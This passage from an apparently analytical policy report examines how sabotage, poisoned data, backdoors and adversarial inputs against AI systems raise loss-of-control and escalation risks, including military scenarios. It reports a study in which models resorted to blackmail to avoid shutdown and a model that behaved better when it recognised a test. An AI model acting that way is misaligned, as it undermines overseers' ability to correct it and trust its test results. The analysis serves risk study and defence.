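They think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. Poisoned data, corrupted weights or faulty cooling could do enough harm, and training is so unpredictable that the cause could stay hidden. States have sabotaged one another's technology before. Besides Stuxnet, Banerjee mentions Operation Merlin, in which the CIA passed flawed nuclear weapon designs to Iran. He knows of no other successful cases, though some may have stayed secret.

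Whether rivals will hold each other back is a separate question from whether that would be good. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* estimates the chance that they will, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China did expect this, he thinks there is a 60% chance that it would delay the American project by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three gives about 25%. These are one researcher's guesses, but they show that the theory can be unlikely to hold even if each step is more likely than not.

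### Observation, recovery and retaliation

A state must know that a dangerous project exists to sabotage it in time. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that chips and data centres, the easiest things to count, are poor guides to progress. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American policymakers in January 2025 with a model that needed far less infrastructure than its American equivalents, partly because of better algorithms. A rival might miss such a breakthrough, or mistake a large civilian cloud project for a race to superintelligence and attack it. If each side fears that the other will strike on poor information, each has a reason to strike first.

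Hendrycks and colleagues partly anticipated this. They suggest that states use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, and that AI inspectors might one day examine a rival's code and report only whether it complies with agreed limits. This would address the problem if the inspectors existed and both sides trusted them. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) contrast AI with missiles covered by a Cold War treaty, which banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25. The two looked the same from outside, and inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons, but no comparable measurement can establish what an AI system might do. Delaney answers that deterrence can survive some uncertainty. Russia does not know exactly which incursion would lead a NATO country to shoot down its aircraft, yet the possibility still restrains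 it. This is a reasonable answer to the lack of clear red lines, but it does not help a state that has not noticed the project at all.

Sabotage may also cause only a short delay. A developer with a saved copy can resume a damaged training run, and a government could move its project underground or spread it across many sites. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that burying a data centre would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Insiders and hackers could still reach the buried site. Delaney adds that a rival could do lasting damage just by claiming to have planted a backdoor, since the owners might then be afraid to use the model for military work. The cost argument is fairly convincing for projects that need one enormous site, but it would be much weaker if developers learned to train frontier models across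 many scattered ones.

The victim might retaliate, and the two most likely rivals both have nuclear weapons. AI infrastructure also supports the wider economy and the armed forces, so an attack meant to stop one project could look like the start of a larger war. To reduce this danger, Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states explain in advance how they would escalate, develop better cyberattacks so they don't have to use missiles, and build data centres far from cities. Starting with minor attacks would also leave time to negotiate. These measures depend on the victim reading the signals correctly and on its leaders being willing to settle even if it makes them look weak. Delaney himself notes that those who favour war might prevail.

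### Does sabotage make loss of control less likely?

Hendrycks and colleagues expect MAIM to prevent many losses of control. They worry most about AI systems that design their own successors with little human involvement, and think a state that pursued this at full speed would very probably lose control. If they are right, almost anything that stops such a project is an improvement. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, rate the risk of losing control as medium if states threaten sabotage, and high if the United States races ahead or governments leave companies mostly alone. But they also rate the risk of war as high when states threaten sabotage, so they prefer an internationally agreed halt, for which they rate both risks as low.

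The case for sabotage holds only if the attack stops the project before it produces a dangerously capable model, researchers use the extra months to make the next attempt safer, and the saboteur does not use them to race ahead itself. Delaney thinks a China worried enough to attack would probably also accept limits on its own AI in return for an American slowdown. Without such a bargain, the delay might only change which country takes the risk.

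Sabotage could also damage the safeguards more than the model. Developers can copy a model's weights and store them in several places, but the filters, monitors, permissions and test records used to control the model are spread over many systems, and some safeguards depend on what staff know. After an attack that deleted code or destroyed servers, a company might have its model running again well before it had restored the safeguards. This assumes that the owners would run the model without its full protection, which is more plausible during a crisis than in peacetime.

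Haste would make loss of control more likely. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that officials in an AI race might accept a 10% or greater chance of losing control if they thought they would otherwise fall behind. They contrast this with the Manhattan Project, where the physicist Arthur Compton set the limit for the risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. A government that has just lost six months to sabotage may rush even more, cut its testing and move the work to secret sites that outside evaluators cannot visit. This argument fails if the attack persuades the government to give up or negotiate, as MAIM's supporters expect.

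Covert tampering could leave a model both capable and corrupted. The saboteur may only want the model to perform poorly, but usually cannot test the result, and the tampering might also cause bad behaviour that nobody chose, through emergent misalignment. If the developers noticed only that the model was weaker than expected, they might train it further until its abilities recovered, without finding the other changes. This would require tampering that is too subtle for the developers to trace but strong enough to survive the later training. If they traced it, they could return to an earlier copy and lose only time.

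Nobody has publicly documented a state sabotaging a frontier training run, so all these arguments rest on judgement. They suggest that the risk of losing control depends heavily on the method of attack. Cutting the power or destroying chips early in a project causes a loss of service but is unlikely to leave a corrupted model behind. Secretly altering data or weights is less likely to start a war, but more likely to leave the victim with a system it cannot reliably control. Hendrycks and colleagues rank attacks by how provocative they are, with covert tampering near the bottom and physical strikes near the top. Ranking them by the danger of leaving a corrupted model in use would reverse those positions.

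MAIM also depends on projects staying vulnerable. Barnett and Scher observe that security would have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists and criminals but weak enough for rival states to see inside and interfere. Delaney lists forgoing the highest level of cybersecurity among the policies a supporter of MAIM might favour. A laboratory that adopted this policy would leave its weights exposed to the intelligence services with the most reason to alter them, including after the model was in use.

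## How deliberate attack changes the risk of losing control

For an attack to cause a loss of control, someone has to attempt it, the attempt has to make the system fail, and the operators have to be unable to recover. The risk is therefore the product of three probabilities:

$$P(\text{loss of control}) = P(\text{attempt}) \times P(\text{failure} \mid \text{attempt}) \times P(\text{no recovery} \mid \text{failure})$$

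The vertical bar means "given". Suppose there is a 20% chance of an attack this year, a 25% chance that an attack makes the system fail, and a 10% chance that the operators cannot recover from that failure. The risk would be 0.2 × 0.25 × 0.1, or 0.5%. Security analysts already use the first two terms. The FAIR Institute's *Fixing NIST 800-30* explains that NIST's guide to risk assessment combines the likelihood that someone starts an attack with the likelihood that the attack does harm. Recovery needs its own term here because operators can correct most induced failures.

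Nobody has reliable values to put into this formula. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) point out in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* that a catastrophic loss of control has never happened, so there is no record to estimate from. They add that researchers have no established way to divide the path to one into measurable steps, and that tests of a model's inclination to misbehave are still too immature to supply the numbers. The formula is therefore more useful for seeing what an attacker changes than for calculating the risk.

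Deliberate attack links the chance of a failure to the chance of recovering from it. Suppose operators can recover from a failure at any time except for one hour in every hundred, when shifts change and nobody is watching closely. A spontaneous failure has a 1% chance of falling in that hour. An attacker who knows the schedule can aim for it, which raises the chance that the failure is unrecoverable from 1% to nearly 100%, even though the system and its staff have not changed. An attacker who knows that recovery is poor also has more reason to attack.

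### What random tests can show

Developers often run a system on many random cases to estimate how likely it is to fail. Suppose it completes 30,000 trials without a failure. If the true failure rate were 1 in 10,000, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the developers can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1 in 10,000.

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) suggests that people may well be satisfied with an AI system that misclassifies only one case in 10,000, provided that the test cases include all the important inputs, in proportion to how often they occur in real use. An opponent who chooses the inputs breaks that condition.

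The failure rate in a random test is an average:

$$p = \sum_x P(x)\, f(x)$$

- *P*(*x*) is how often the input *x* occurs in the test.
- *f*(*x*) is the chance that the system fails when it receives *x*.

An attacker who deceives a system in use changes *P*, the distribution of inputs, but not *f*(*x*), the probability that the system fails on input *x*. If the attacker can present any input, the best choice is to repeat the one with the highest *f*(*x*), which raises the failure rate to that maximum. For example, an input that always causes a failure but occurs once in 100,000 trials would hardly affect the average failure rate without an attacker, but an attacker could repeat it and make the system fail every time.

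In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) measured how much faster a deliberate search can find failures than random testing. They trained simulated humanoids to stay standing, and the typical one fell about once in 110,000 random trials. They then trained a second program on records of earlier versions of the same humanoid, which fell more often, to predict which starting positions would lead to a fall. Using these predictions to choose starting positions, they typically found a fall within 33 trials.

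A system that fails once in 110,000 trials has about a 76% chance of passing a 30,000-trial test without a failure. The search also used only starting positions that the random test could have drawn, so even a perfectly representative test would usually have missed these failures.

The developer has the training records that made this search so quick, but an outside attacker rarely would, so the method may help defenders more if they search first. The method works only if the finished system fails in ways similar to its earlier versions.

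Newer statistical methods have the same limit. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) estimates the chance that a system's next output will contain a kind of failure that testers have not seen before. Developers can check the estimate after every trial and stop testing when it is low enough. But the guarantee holds only if the test inputs come from the same distribution as those in real use, or from one that differs in a known way. *Towards Logical Specification of Statistical Machine Learning* (2019) notes that defenders usually do not know the distribution of an attacker's inputs in advance and have to reason about the worst case instead.

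A low estimate from Li and colleagues' method is still reassuring about ordinary use. But if even one rare failure remains, an attacker who finds it can trigger it repeatedly until someone fixes it.

### A fleet of 100 systems

An attack can matter a great deal while barely changing the average number of failures. Suppose an armed force has 100 AI systems, each making one decision an hour, and each decision has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, independently of the others. The systems make 876,000 decisions a year, of which about 88 fail, so the staff deal with a failure roughly every four days. The chance that 50 or more systems fail in the same hour at some point in the year is less than 1 in 10¹⁶⁷, which is effectively zero.

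Adding a 5% chance each year of one attack that disables 80 systems together raises the expected number of failures by 0.05 × 80 = 4, from about 88 to about 92. That increase is smaller than the normal variation from year to year, but the chance that at least 50 systems fail together rises to about 5%. In 19 years out of 20, no attack would succeed, and the force's records would look the same as before.

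The example exaggerates the contrast, because 100 copies of one model would not fail independently. A faulty update or unfamiliar weather could make most of them fail at once without any attack. Engineers call this kind of simultaneous failure from a shared cause a *common-mode failure*. An attack still differs because the attacker can wait until the force most needs its systems, while a faulty update is about as likely to do damage on a quiet day as on a busy one.

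The 5% is also the chance of a mass failure, not of a loss of control. If the operators could restore the systems or shut them down safely in nine out of ten such failures, the chance of losing control would be 0.5%.

### Buying from two suppliers

The force could protect itself by using more than one model. Suppose it runs half its systems on one supplier's model and half on another's, and the two models have independent weaknesses. Each model has a 5% chance of being successfully attacked during the year, and a successful attack would disable 40 systems, or 80% of those using that model. To disable at least 50, the attacker has to succeed against both models at the same time. The chance that both are successfully attacked during the year is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%.

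The chance that at least one attack succeeds rises to 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%, while the expected number of failures from attacks is still four. The force has exchanged a small chance of disaster for a larger chance of a lesser setback, which is worthwhile if it can cope with losing 40 systems. If losing 40 would also be disastrous, adding the second supplier has almost doubled the risk of disaster.

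Adding a third supplier would not necessarily help. With the systems split equally among three suppliers, any two successful attacks would disable about 53 systems, so the chance of losing at least 50 would be about 0.7%, higher than with two suppliers.

All this assumes that the two models have different weaknesses. The benefit shrinks if an attack that works on one is likely to work on the other:

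| Chance that the second model falls if the first does | Chance that at least 50 systems fail together | Chance that at least one attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (independent weaknesses) | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| 50% | 2.5% | 7.5% |
| 100% (fully shared weakness) | 5% | 5% |

With a fully shared weakness, the risk of a mass failure is the same as if the force had bought everything from one supplier.

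Models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. This is a problem for armed forces, which will want the most accurate models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found similarly correlated errors in forecasting, which is closer to what a decision-support system does. On 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82.

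Voting among several versions of a program improves reliability less than it would if the versions failed independently. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 problems. Taking the majority verdict of five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. That share fell below 30% when one model had written all the programs.

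In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated a 1986 experiment with AI agents in place of human programmers. The agents wrote 48 versions of a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. In a million random tests, two or more versions failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification that every agent had received. Voting among three versions still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single version to 131.

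These experiments measured spontaneous errors, but the evidence on attacks supports the same conclusion. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes research in which adversarial inputs designed for one model also defeated others, to the extent that the models shared structure. The attack on KataGo also carried over to other Go programs.

CNAS recommends that agencies using AI in sensitive work consider buying models from at least two independent developers, partly so that one model can check another. However, Kim and colleagues found that models used as graders tended to overrate less accurate models, because they accepted wrong answers they would have given themselves.

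A buyer could choose suppliers by how differently their models behave. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) tested 38 models by compressing their answers, since two texts with similar patterns take up less space when compressed together. The pairs with the most similar patterns averaged 0.167 on a scale where zero means no more shared failure than chance, and the least similar pairs averaged 0.086. Whether the answers differed in meaning had almost no effect on shared failure. The compression test takes little computing power and needs no access to a model's weights, but nobody has shown that it predicts which models will fall to the same attack.

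Different models can also fail together when they depend on the same outside source or infrastructure. If both read the same intelligence feed or run in the same data centre, an attacker can corrupt the feed or attack the data centre without targeting either model directly.

### Where recovery fails

Safety engineers can use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find out why operators cannot correct a system. STPA treats the operators and the system as a control loop, in which the operators send commands, receive feedback, and decide what to do based on their understanding of how the system works. An accident can happen even if every component does what its designers intended, for instance because a correct command arrives too late. For each command, the analyst asks what would happen if the operators did not give it, gave it when they should not have, gave it at the wrong time, or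 kept it in force for the wrong length of time.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to AI systems. The paper does not cover malicious people, but the control loop can break in the same places whether or not anyone intends it.

| Part of the loop | How it can fail without an attacker | An attack with a similar effect |
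|---|---|---|
| The AI system | It pursues an unintended goal and disregards commands that conflict with it | A backdoor makes it disregard commands when a trigger appears |
| Feedback to operators | Reports are late or incomplete | An intruder substitutes reports that look normal |
| Operators' understanding | Operators overestimate the system or do not know how an update has changed it | Someone secretly replaces the model they tested |
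| Command path | A network delay or authentication fault holds up a command | Jamming cuts the link |

Repairing one part of the loop may achieve little if another part is broken. For example, accurate screens don't help if the command cannot get through. A drill that tests only the off switch therefore leaves most of the loop untested.

Time matters as much as access. Carlucci and colleagues used public documents to model a typical AI company that uses coding agents internally, and one of their concerns was a 30-minute delay in monitoring. That delay is short enough for a system that makes one decision an hour, but an agent that acts once a second could take 1,800 actions before anyone saw the first. If some of those actions delete backups or change passwords, a command that the operators could have used at the start may no longer work.

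They also found that the companies' published frameworks mention the power to pause or restrict a system but do not say who holds it. The frameworks name someone who can temporarily extend a system's use before an audit, but nobody with the matching power to reduce it. Companies may have settled this privately. If they have not, they might have to work out who can switch the system off while an attack is under way.

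Barrett and colleagues warn that operators who depend on an AI system may also be unwilling to take it offline, even when they know they should. This would be a particular problem in war, when switching off a compromised air-defence system could leave a city undefended. Barrett and colleagues also observe that safeguards tend to decay during quiet periods, as staff become complacent, until some event exposes several weaknesses at once. An attacker can deliberately cause such an event, though regular audits should catch some of the decay beforehand.

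### A poisoned decision-support system

Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, think that requiring a person to approve a decision-support system's recommendations before anything happens makes recovery look easier than it is, because the software has already shaped the choice before the commander sees it. They point out that the Pentagon's main policy on lethal autonomy, Directive 3000.09, covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but not decision-support systems.

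Suppose a rival has poisoned the training data of a targeting system. The system now lists some empty buildings as command posts and omits some of the rival's missile launchers. An officer receives the list, which gives each target a confidence level, a summary of the sources and an estimate of the harm to civilians.

The AI system's failure also makes much of the officer's feedback unreliable, because the corrupted model may have produced the confidence levels and summaries too. The officer mistakenly believes the system is reliable, because it passed its tests and has been right all week. People tend to trust automated advice too much (automation bias), and Rosen and Anderson-Samways expect this to be worse when the software combines many steps of analysis into one recommendation. The command path still works, so the officer could reject any target or stop using the system, but sees no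 reason to.

Spot checks would catch some of the damage. If 10 of 1,000 targets were false and the staff thoroughly checked 50 at random, they would have about a 40% chance of finding at least one false target. Even then, they might dismiss it as an ordinary mistake. Checking the list would never reveal the missing launchers, because they are not on it. To find those, someone would have to search the original intelligence without the system's help, a skill officers may lose if they rely on the software for long enough.

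Rosen and Anderson-Samways recommend that people carefully review every target the system generates and that one named person be accountable for each engagement. At half an hour per target, 1,000 targets a day would require about 21 reviewers on duty at all times. A large armed force could staff that, but would find it harder to give the reviewers evidence that had not passed through the same system, and enough time to use it when a target is about to move.

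A single false target that an officer approves is an error rather than a loss of control. But if the system keeps steering decisions in the rival's favour and nobody notices, the people responsible have lost control in the sense that they can no longer reliably direct or correct it, even though they can still switch it off. They are still better off than operators facing an agent that resists shutdown, because they could regain control as soon as they recognised the pattern.

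### Triggering misalignment that already exists

If training has already given a model the wrong objective, an attacker may be able to cause harm without corrupting the model, by creating the conditions in which that objective is harmful. For example, the agent that learned to run right instead of fetching the coin would fail if an attacker moved the coin. CNAS expects hidden misalignment to be more likely to surface in war, when conditions are unfamiliar and adversaries are trying to disrupt AI systems.

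Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe several ways in which a decision-support system might be misaligned without an attacker, and an enemy could exploit each of them. A system might learn to prefer low-value targets because they are easy to confirm, and the enemy could then present it with many such targets. A system rewarded for following established doctrine might give poor advice against irregular tactics, which the enemy could adopt. They also mention simulated nuclear crises in which language models tended to favour escalation under time pressure, which an enemy can create.

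An experiment from June 2025 suggests how an attacker might use such tendencies. According to CNAS, Anthropic researchers placed leading models in a simulated company where they could read and send email. In one scenario, the model faced decommissioning and discovered that an executive was having an affair. The models regularly resorted to blackmail to avoid being shut down. Critics called the scenarios unrealistic, and the researchers acknowledged that a real deployment was unlikely to combine so many cues for misbehaviour.

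That answer is reasonable if the cues have to come together by chance, but weaker if an adversary can send the emails. The attacker would still have to know which cues affect the model in use, and would have little control over what the model did next. Developers have also made some progress, which CNAS calls fitful, and several newer models have been both more capable and less prone to misbehave.

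Ordinary testing may not find these tendencies. CNAS reports that in some tests for misalignment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave signs of recognising a possible test more than 80% of the time, compared with less than 10% for its predecessor. When Anthropic suppressed the internal activity associated with this recognition, the model misbehaved more. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, its test results are not a reliable guide to its behaviour in real use, and an attacker may be able to provoke misbehaviour that the developers never saw.

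In *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, Rescorla (2026) writes that an attacker who can supply a model's input can deliberately trigger misbehaviour, and that nobody knows how to eliminate the risk entirely. The best current practice is to assume the model will misbehave and limit the damage it can do. This works against both accidental and deliberately triggered failures. Removing the underlying flaw also works against both, since an attacker cannot trigger a tendency the model no longer has.

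### Reasons for an attacker to hold back

The fleet example assumes a 5% annual chance of a successful attack, but the real figure could be much lower. Access to a classified system is expensive and may take years to gain. A spy agency that has access may prefer to read the rival's targeting data secretly, because sabotage could reveal the intrusion and end the supply of intelligence.

Gaining access may be getting easier, however. Rescorla says that AI models are already very effective at finding and exploiting software weaknesses, and that the situation favours attackers and may continue to for some time. Attacks through a camera or an email need no break-in, although the attacker still has to learn what will deceive the system.

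Attacks also stop working as developers update their models. If each update had a 50% chance of removing a particular weakness, the weakness would have less than a 2% chance of surviving six updates, so a rival could not rely on an attack prepared years before a war. But some weaknesses last much longer, as KataGo's did, and poisoned text in a public archive could end up in the training data of one model after another. A rival who expects an attack to stop working may also use it sooner.

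Attackers are probably most reluctant to cause a loss of control when the possible damage is greatest, because they could suffer it too. If a state made its enemy's armed drones uncontrollable, the drones could attack that state's own troops. If it released a highly capable AI system from its owners' control, the system might not stay in the owners' country. Most governments would therefore prefer to cause a failure whose extent and duration they can predict, such as a blinded radar. A terrorist group that wanted indiscriminate harm, or a government that expected to lose power anyway, would be less restrained.

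These considerations reduce the chance of an attempt, but they do not make the fleet's systems fail independently. If the chance of the attack were 0.1% a year instead of 5%, the risk of a mass failure would be about 0.1% a year, still far higher than if the systems' errors were independent.

Restraint also depends on attackers knowing what their attack will do, which they can seldom test on the real system. An attempt to make a rival's model slightly less accurate could do much more damage than intended if the model had a hidden flaw or its operators were slow to notice the attack.

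## How an induced failure could escalate a conflict

The damage from an attack on an AI system also depends on how the victim's government responds. Its leaders have to work out what happened, sometimes very quickly, and the failed system may have been one of their main sources of information.

### Three routes to escalation

*Reducing the Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Military Decision Advantage* (Hoffman and Kim, 2023), a policy brief for the Georgetown University research centre CSET, describes how an AI failure could lead to accidental, inadvertent or deliberate escalation of a conflict. In a hypothetical standoff between two states over a strait, Blue relies on AI and Red interferes with it.

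Accidental escalation can begin when interference has effects that the attacker did not foresee. For example, Red corrupts the position data that Blue's armed patrol drones receive, expecting the drones to fly home. But Blue has recently updated them to navigate by camera when their position data looks wrong, and one strays into Red's waters and sinks a patrol boat. Neither government wanted this. It could happen only because Red knew too little about the drones, and because they were armed and could do serious harm before anyone stopped them.

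Inadvertent escalation can begin when a compromised system gives leaders false information. For example, Red might try to look stronger than it is and make Blue back down by feeding Blue's intelligence software the signals of two missile brigades that do not exist. Blue's leaders might instead conclude that an invasion is coming and move their own missiles forward, but only if they act before checking the report against a source that Red has not corrupted. Bad information can also arise without an attacker, and Hoffman and Kim include systems that are badly trained or used for the wrong kind of problem. A third state might also send the false signals to start a war between Red and Blue. This is called catalytic escalation, and War on the Rocks lists it among the nuclear risks of the digital age.

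A state can escalate deliberately after discovering that one of its systems has been compromised. Suppose Blue's engineers find a backdoor in the software that plans the movements of its mobile missile launchers. They cannot tell what it does or whether other systems have one too. Although nothing has malfunctioned, Blue's generals warn that the launchers may fail if war comes, and the president orders an attack on Red's missile bases while the launchers still work. This decision makes sense only if war seems close and striking first seems better than waiting. Delaney's suggestion that a rival could deter a state just by claiming to have planted a backdoor looks much riskier in such a crisis, because leaders who believed the claim might react in the same way.

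Few conflicts have broken out without policymakers' authorisation (CNAS, 2024), which gives some reason to doubt that such incidents often lead to war. After the sinking of the patrol boat, for example, Red's leaders would still have to decide whether to fight over it. The historical record is less reassuring about the other two cases, in which false or frightening information leads Blue's leaders to authorise the escalation.

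### Accident or attack?

When an AI system fails in a crisis, its owners may not know whether anyone caused the failure. They can be right or wrong in two ways:

| | The victim believes it was an accident | The victim believes it was an attack |
|---|---|---|
| **It was an accident** | Engineers repair the system and the crisis gets no worse | The victim may retaliate against a country that did nothing |
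| **It was an attack** | The attacker keeps its access and can use it again | The victim can close the weakness and respond, but may still blame the wrong country |

Mistaking an accident for an attack is usually the more dangerous error in a crisis. The accused country knows that it did nothing, so it is likely to see any retaliation as unprovoked aggression. The American air strikes after the imagined attacks in the Gulf of Tonkin followed this pattern. A government that mistakes an attack for an accident keeps the peace for the moment, and one that wants to avoid a war might even pretend to make this mistake. However, the attacker could use the same weakness again when the victim most needs the system.

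Evidence of an attack can be hard to find. An intruder may leave traces in logs or altered weights, but a false radar signal leaves the victim's computers unchanged. Attackers may also hide their work, as Stuxnet's makers did by showing operators normal readings. A rival that is innocent cannot prove that it did nothing.

A crisis also makes people more likely to suspect an attack, and with good reason. Suppose Blue's warning system has a 1% chance of failing by itself in any week, and the chance that Red makes it fail is 0.1% in an ordinary week and 5% in a crisis week. If the system fails in an ordinary week, the probability that Red caused it is about 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 1), or 9%. In a crisis, it is about 5 ÷ (5 + 1), or 83%. One in six failures during crises would still be an accident. If the unfamiliar conditions of a crisis also raised the system's own failure rate to 5%, half would be accidents.

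How sure Blue should be before it acts depends on the cost of each mistake. In a simplified form, a response makes sense only if:

$$p > \frac{F}{F + M}$$

- *p* is the probability that the failure was an attack.
- *F* is the cost of making this response to an accident.
- *M* is the cost of failing to make it after a real attack.

If wrongly retaliating would do nine times as much harm as leaving an attack unanswered, Blue should be more than 90% sure it was attacked before it retaliates, so 83% is not enough. Switching to a backup system does little harm if the failure turns out to be an accident. If *F* is a twentieth of *M* for that step, Blue should switch whenever *p* is above about 5%, as it is even in an ordinary week. No government can measure these harms precisely, but the comparison supports starting with steps that make sense for both an attack and an accident, such as isolating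 the system and using a backup.

After a Blue drone sinks its patrol boat, Red also has to decide whether Blue meant to do it. If Red's intelligence service secretly corrupted the drone's data, Red's navy may not know that its own side caused the attack. Blue may insist that the sinking was an accident, but *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* notes that this is hard to signal convincingly when software is involved.

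### Entering a rival's networks in peacetime

A government may discover a rival in its networks long before any crisis. In *AI and the Future of Cyber Competition*, Hoffman (2021) argues that AI could make such intrusions more common, and that defenders as well as attackers would have reason to carry them out. He presents this as a speculative worst case. His argument concerns trained models that protect computer networks by spotting malicious software or rearranging the network to trap an intruder.

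Attackers would want to break in early because it is easier to deceive a model once they know how it works. Researchers at the security firm Skylight Cyber found that an antivirus product made by Cylance strongly associated certain strings of characters with harmless files. When they added such strings to 384 malicious files, the product classified 84% of them as harmless. Cylance disputed that the method worked universally and said it had quickly fixed the flaw. The researchers could study a product on sale to the public, but an attacker might have to break into a government network to learn as much about a secret system.

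Defenders have a different reason to search a rival's networks. Retraining a model against one deception may leave it open to another, so they would benefit greatly from knowing which attacks the rival has prepared, and its networks are the obvious place to look.

A rival that finds intruders in its systems cannot easily tell why they are there, because the access that lets a defender read about planned attacks could also let an attacker prepare one. The rival may respond with intrusions of its own. In a crisis, it might discover an intrusion that took place months earlier and mistake it for preparation for an imminent attack, with no quick way to check whether the intruder had found a fatal flaw in its defences. Hoffman adds that a state with an attack ready may be tempted to use it early in a crisis, before a change to the rival's model makes it useless.

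Hoffman acknowledges that real cyber operations have rarely provoked a forceful response. The difficulty of deceiving an unfamiliar model might also help to keep the peace, because a government that needs months to prepare an attack cannot use one to retaliate on impulse. When armed forces use commercial models, rivals have less reason to break in, since anyone can study the public version. The argument that such operations could escalate a conflict is therefore strongest for secret systems, which include those whose compromise would most alarm governments.

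### Reasons for caution

All of this assumes that armed forces will depend on AI systems that rivals can corrupt. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who worked at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, doubts that they will rely on AI carelessly when nuclear weapons are involved. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, he responds to the wider literature on AI and nuclear risk, but much of what he says also applies to Hoffman and Kim's argument.

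His most important point is that armed forces want systems that work, and a system with large vulnerabilities doesn't work. They test their equipment strictly and increasingly understand how trained models can fail. AI is hard to validate, which is already a major obstacle to its adoption by the American military. Leaders also want to control whether a conflict escalates, so they have a strong reason not to leave a nuclear decision to software. If they learn that a rival could poison or hack an AI system, they may well use it less.

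Horowitz expects a state's confidence in its ability to retaliate to matter a great deal, because a state that is sure its nuclear forces would survive a first strike has little reason to accept a faster but less reliable warning system. He thinks AI is unlikely to undermine this confidence soon. To destroy a rival's mobile launchers, for example, an attacker would have to track all of them across a large country and strike before they moved. States that feel less secure, such as North Korea or perhaps Pakistan, may be more tempted to automate. AI software that recognised a missile launch sooner could also make a crisis safer by giving leaders more time to think.

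He does not dismiss the danger. He expects people to trust a new technology too much at first, then too little, and finally about as much as it deserves. AI is most likely to harm strategic stability in the first period.

Horowitz's argument is a strong reply to the scenario in which Blue finds a backdoor in its launcher software. If Blue also has nuclear-armed submarines that do not use the software, it can still retaliate after an attack and has much less reason to strike first. But this restraint depends on Blue's leaders trusting the submarines, and finding the backdoor may make them wonder what else Red has compromised. Both views could be right, because Horowitz mainly explains how much risk states will accept when they adopt AI, while Hoffman and Kim consider what could happen after an adopted system fails.

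The argument from caution is less convincing for conventional forces. The Pentagon showed little of the caution Horowitz describes when it judged, in its January memorandum, that the risks of moving too slowly were greater than those of imperfect alignment. American policy on nuclear weapons has been more careful, and in 2022 the Defense Department promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to the president's decisions on using them. But a conventional system can also start a crisis, and Horowitz accepts that command systems shared by nuclear and conventional forces complicate his case.

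### The false alarm of 1983

The best-known example of human caution preventing a disaster is the Soviet false alarm of 1983, when the watch officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction instead of an American attack. Horowitz thinks nuclear war could easily have followed if Petrov had trusted the machine.

A person in Petrov's position can stop a false warning before it reaches the leaders who would have to act on it. But a single case is little evidence of how often people would do so. Even if only one officer in 20 would have doubted the alarm, there was a 5% chance that such an officer would be on duty. No one knows what Petrov's superiors would have done if he had reported an attack, and they might also have doubted the warning.

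Nobody had designed the 1983 false alarm to convince the officer on watch. An attacker who knew that watch officers look for confirmation from a second sensor could try to falsify both. An attacker might also cause so many false alarms that officers would dismiss a real warning. Hoffman calls such operations attacks on trust. He mentions a 2015 accusation that the security company Kaspersky had uploaded fake samples to a shared database to make competitors' antivirus software flag legitimate files. Kaspersky denied the accusation.

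Future officers in Petrov's position may find it harder to doubt their machines. Horowitz cites experiments by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in which people who monitored a system with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse than people without one. Those with the aid missed events it had not pointed out, and they followed its bad advice even when it contradicted their training and other, fully reliable indicators. Another weakness of a trained early-warning model is that developers would have to train it on simulated data, because there is no large record of nuclear attacks.

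### Restraint and verification

Hoffman and Kim recommend that the United States commit to restraint in operations against AI systems where the risk of escalation is significant, and encourage China to do the same. The narrowest such commitment would bar operations against AI linked to nuclear command. This could benefit both countries, since neither wants the other's warning or launch systems to malfunction.

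A ban on attacking protected systems would be extremely difficult to verify. No inspector could confirm that a rival's intelligence service had stayed out of every protected network, so each government would have to detect violations itself. Governments would also have to agree on which systems the ban covered, and a list of those systems would be very useful to anyone planning to attack them. Some command systems serve both nuclear and conventional forces. *Escalation through Entanglement* warns that non-nuclear attacks on such systems could lead to nuclear war, partly because the victim might misinterpret their purpose. An attack on an AI system that handled warnings of both nuclear and conventional attacks could be misinterpreted in the same way.

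A ban could help even without verification, because it would give commanders and lawyers on each side a clear reason to refuse a risky operation. But it might also make a discovered intrusion more alarming, since the rival would have broken a promise to carry it out.

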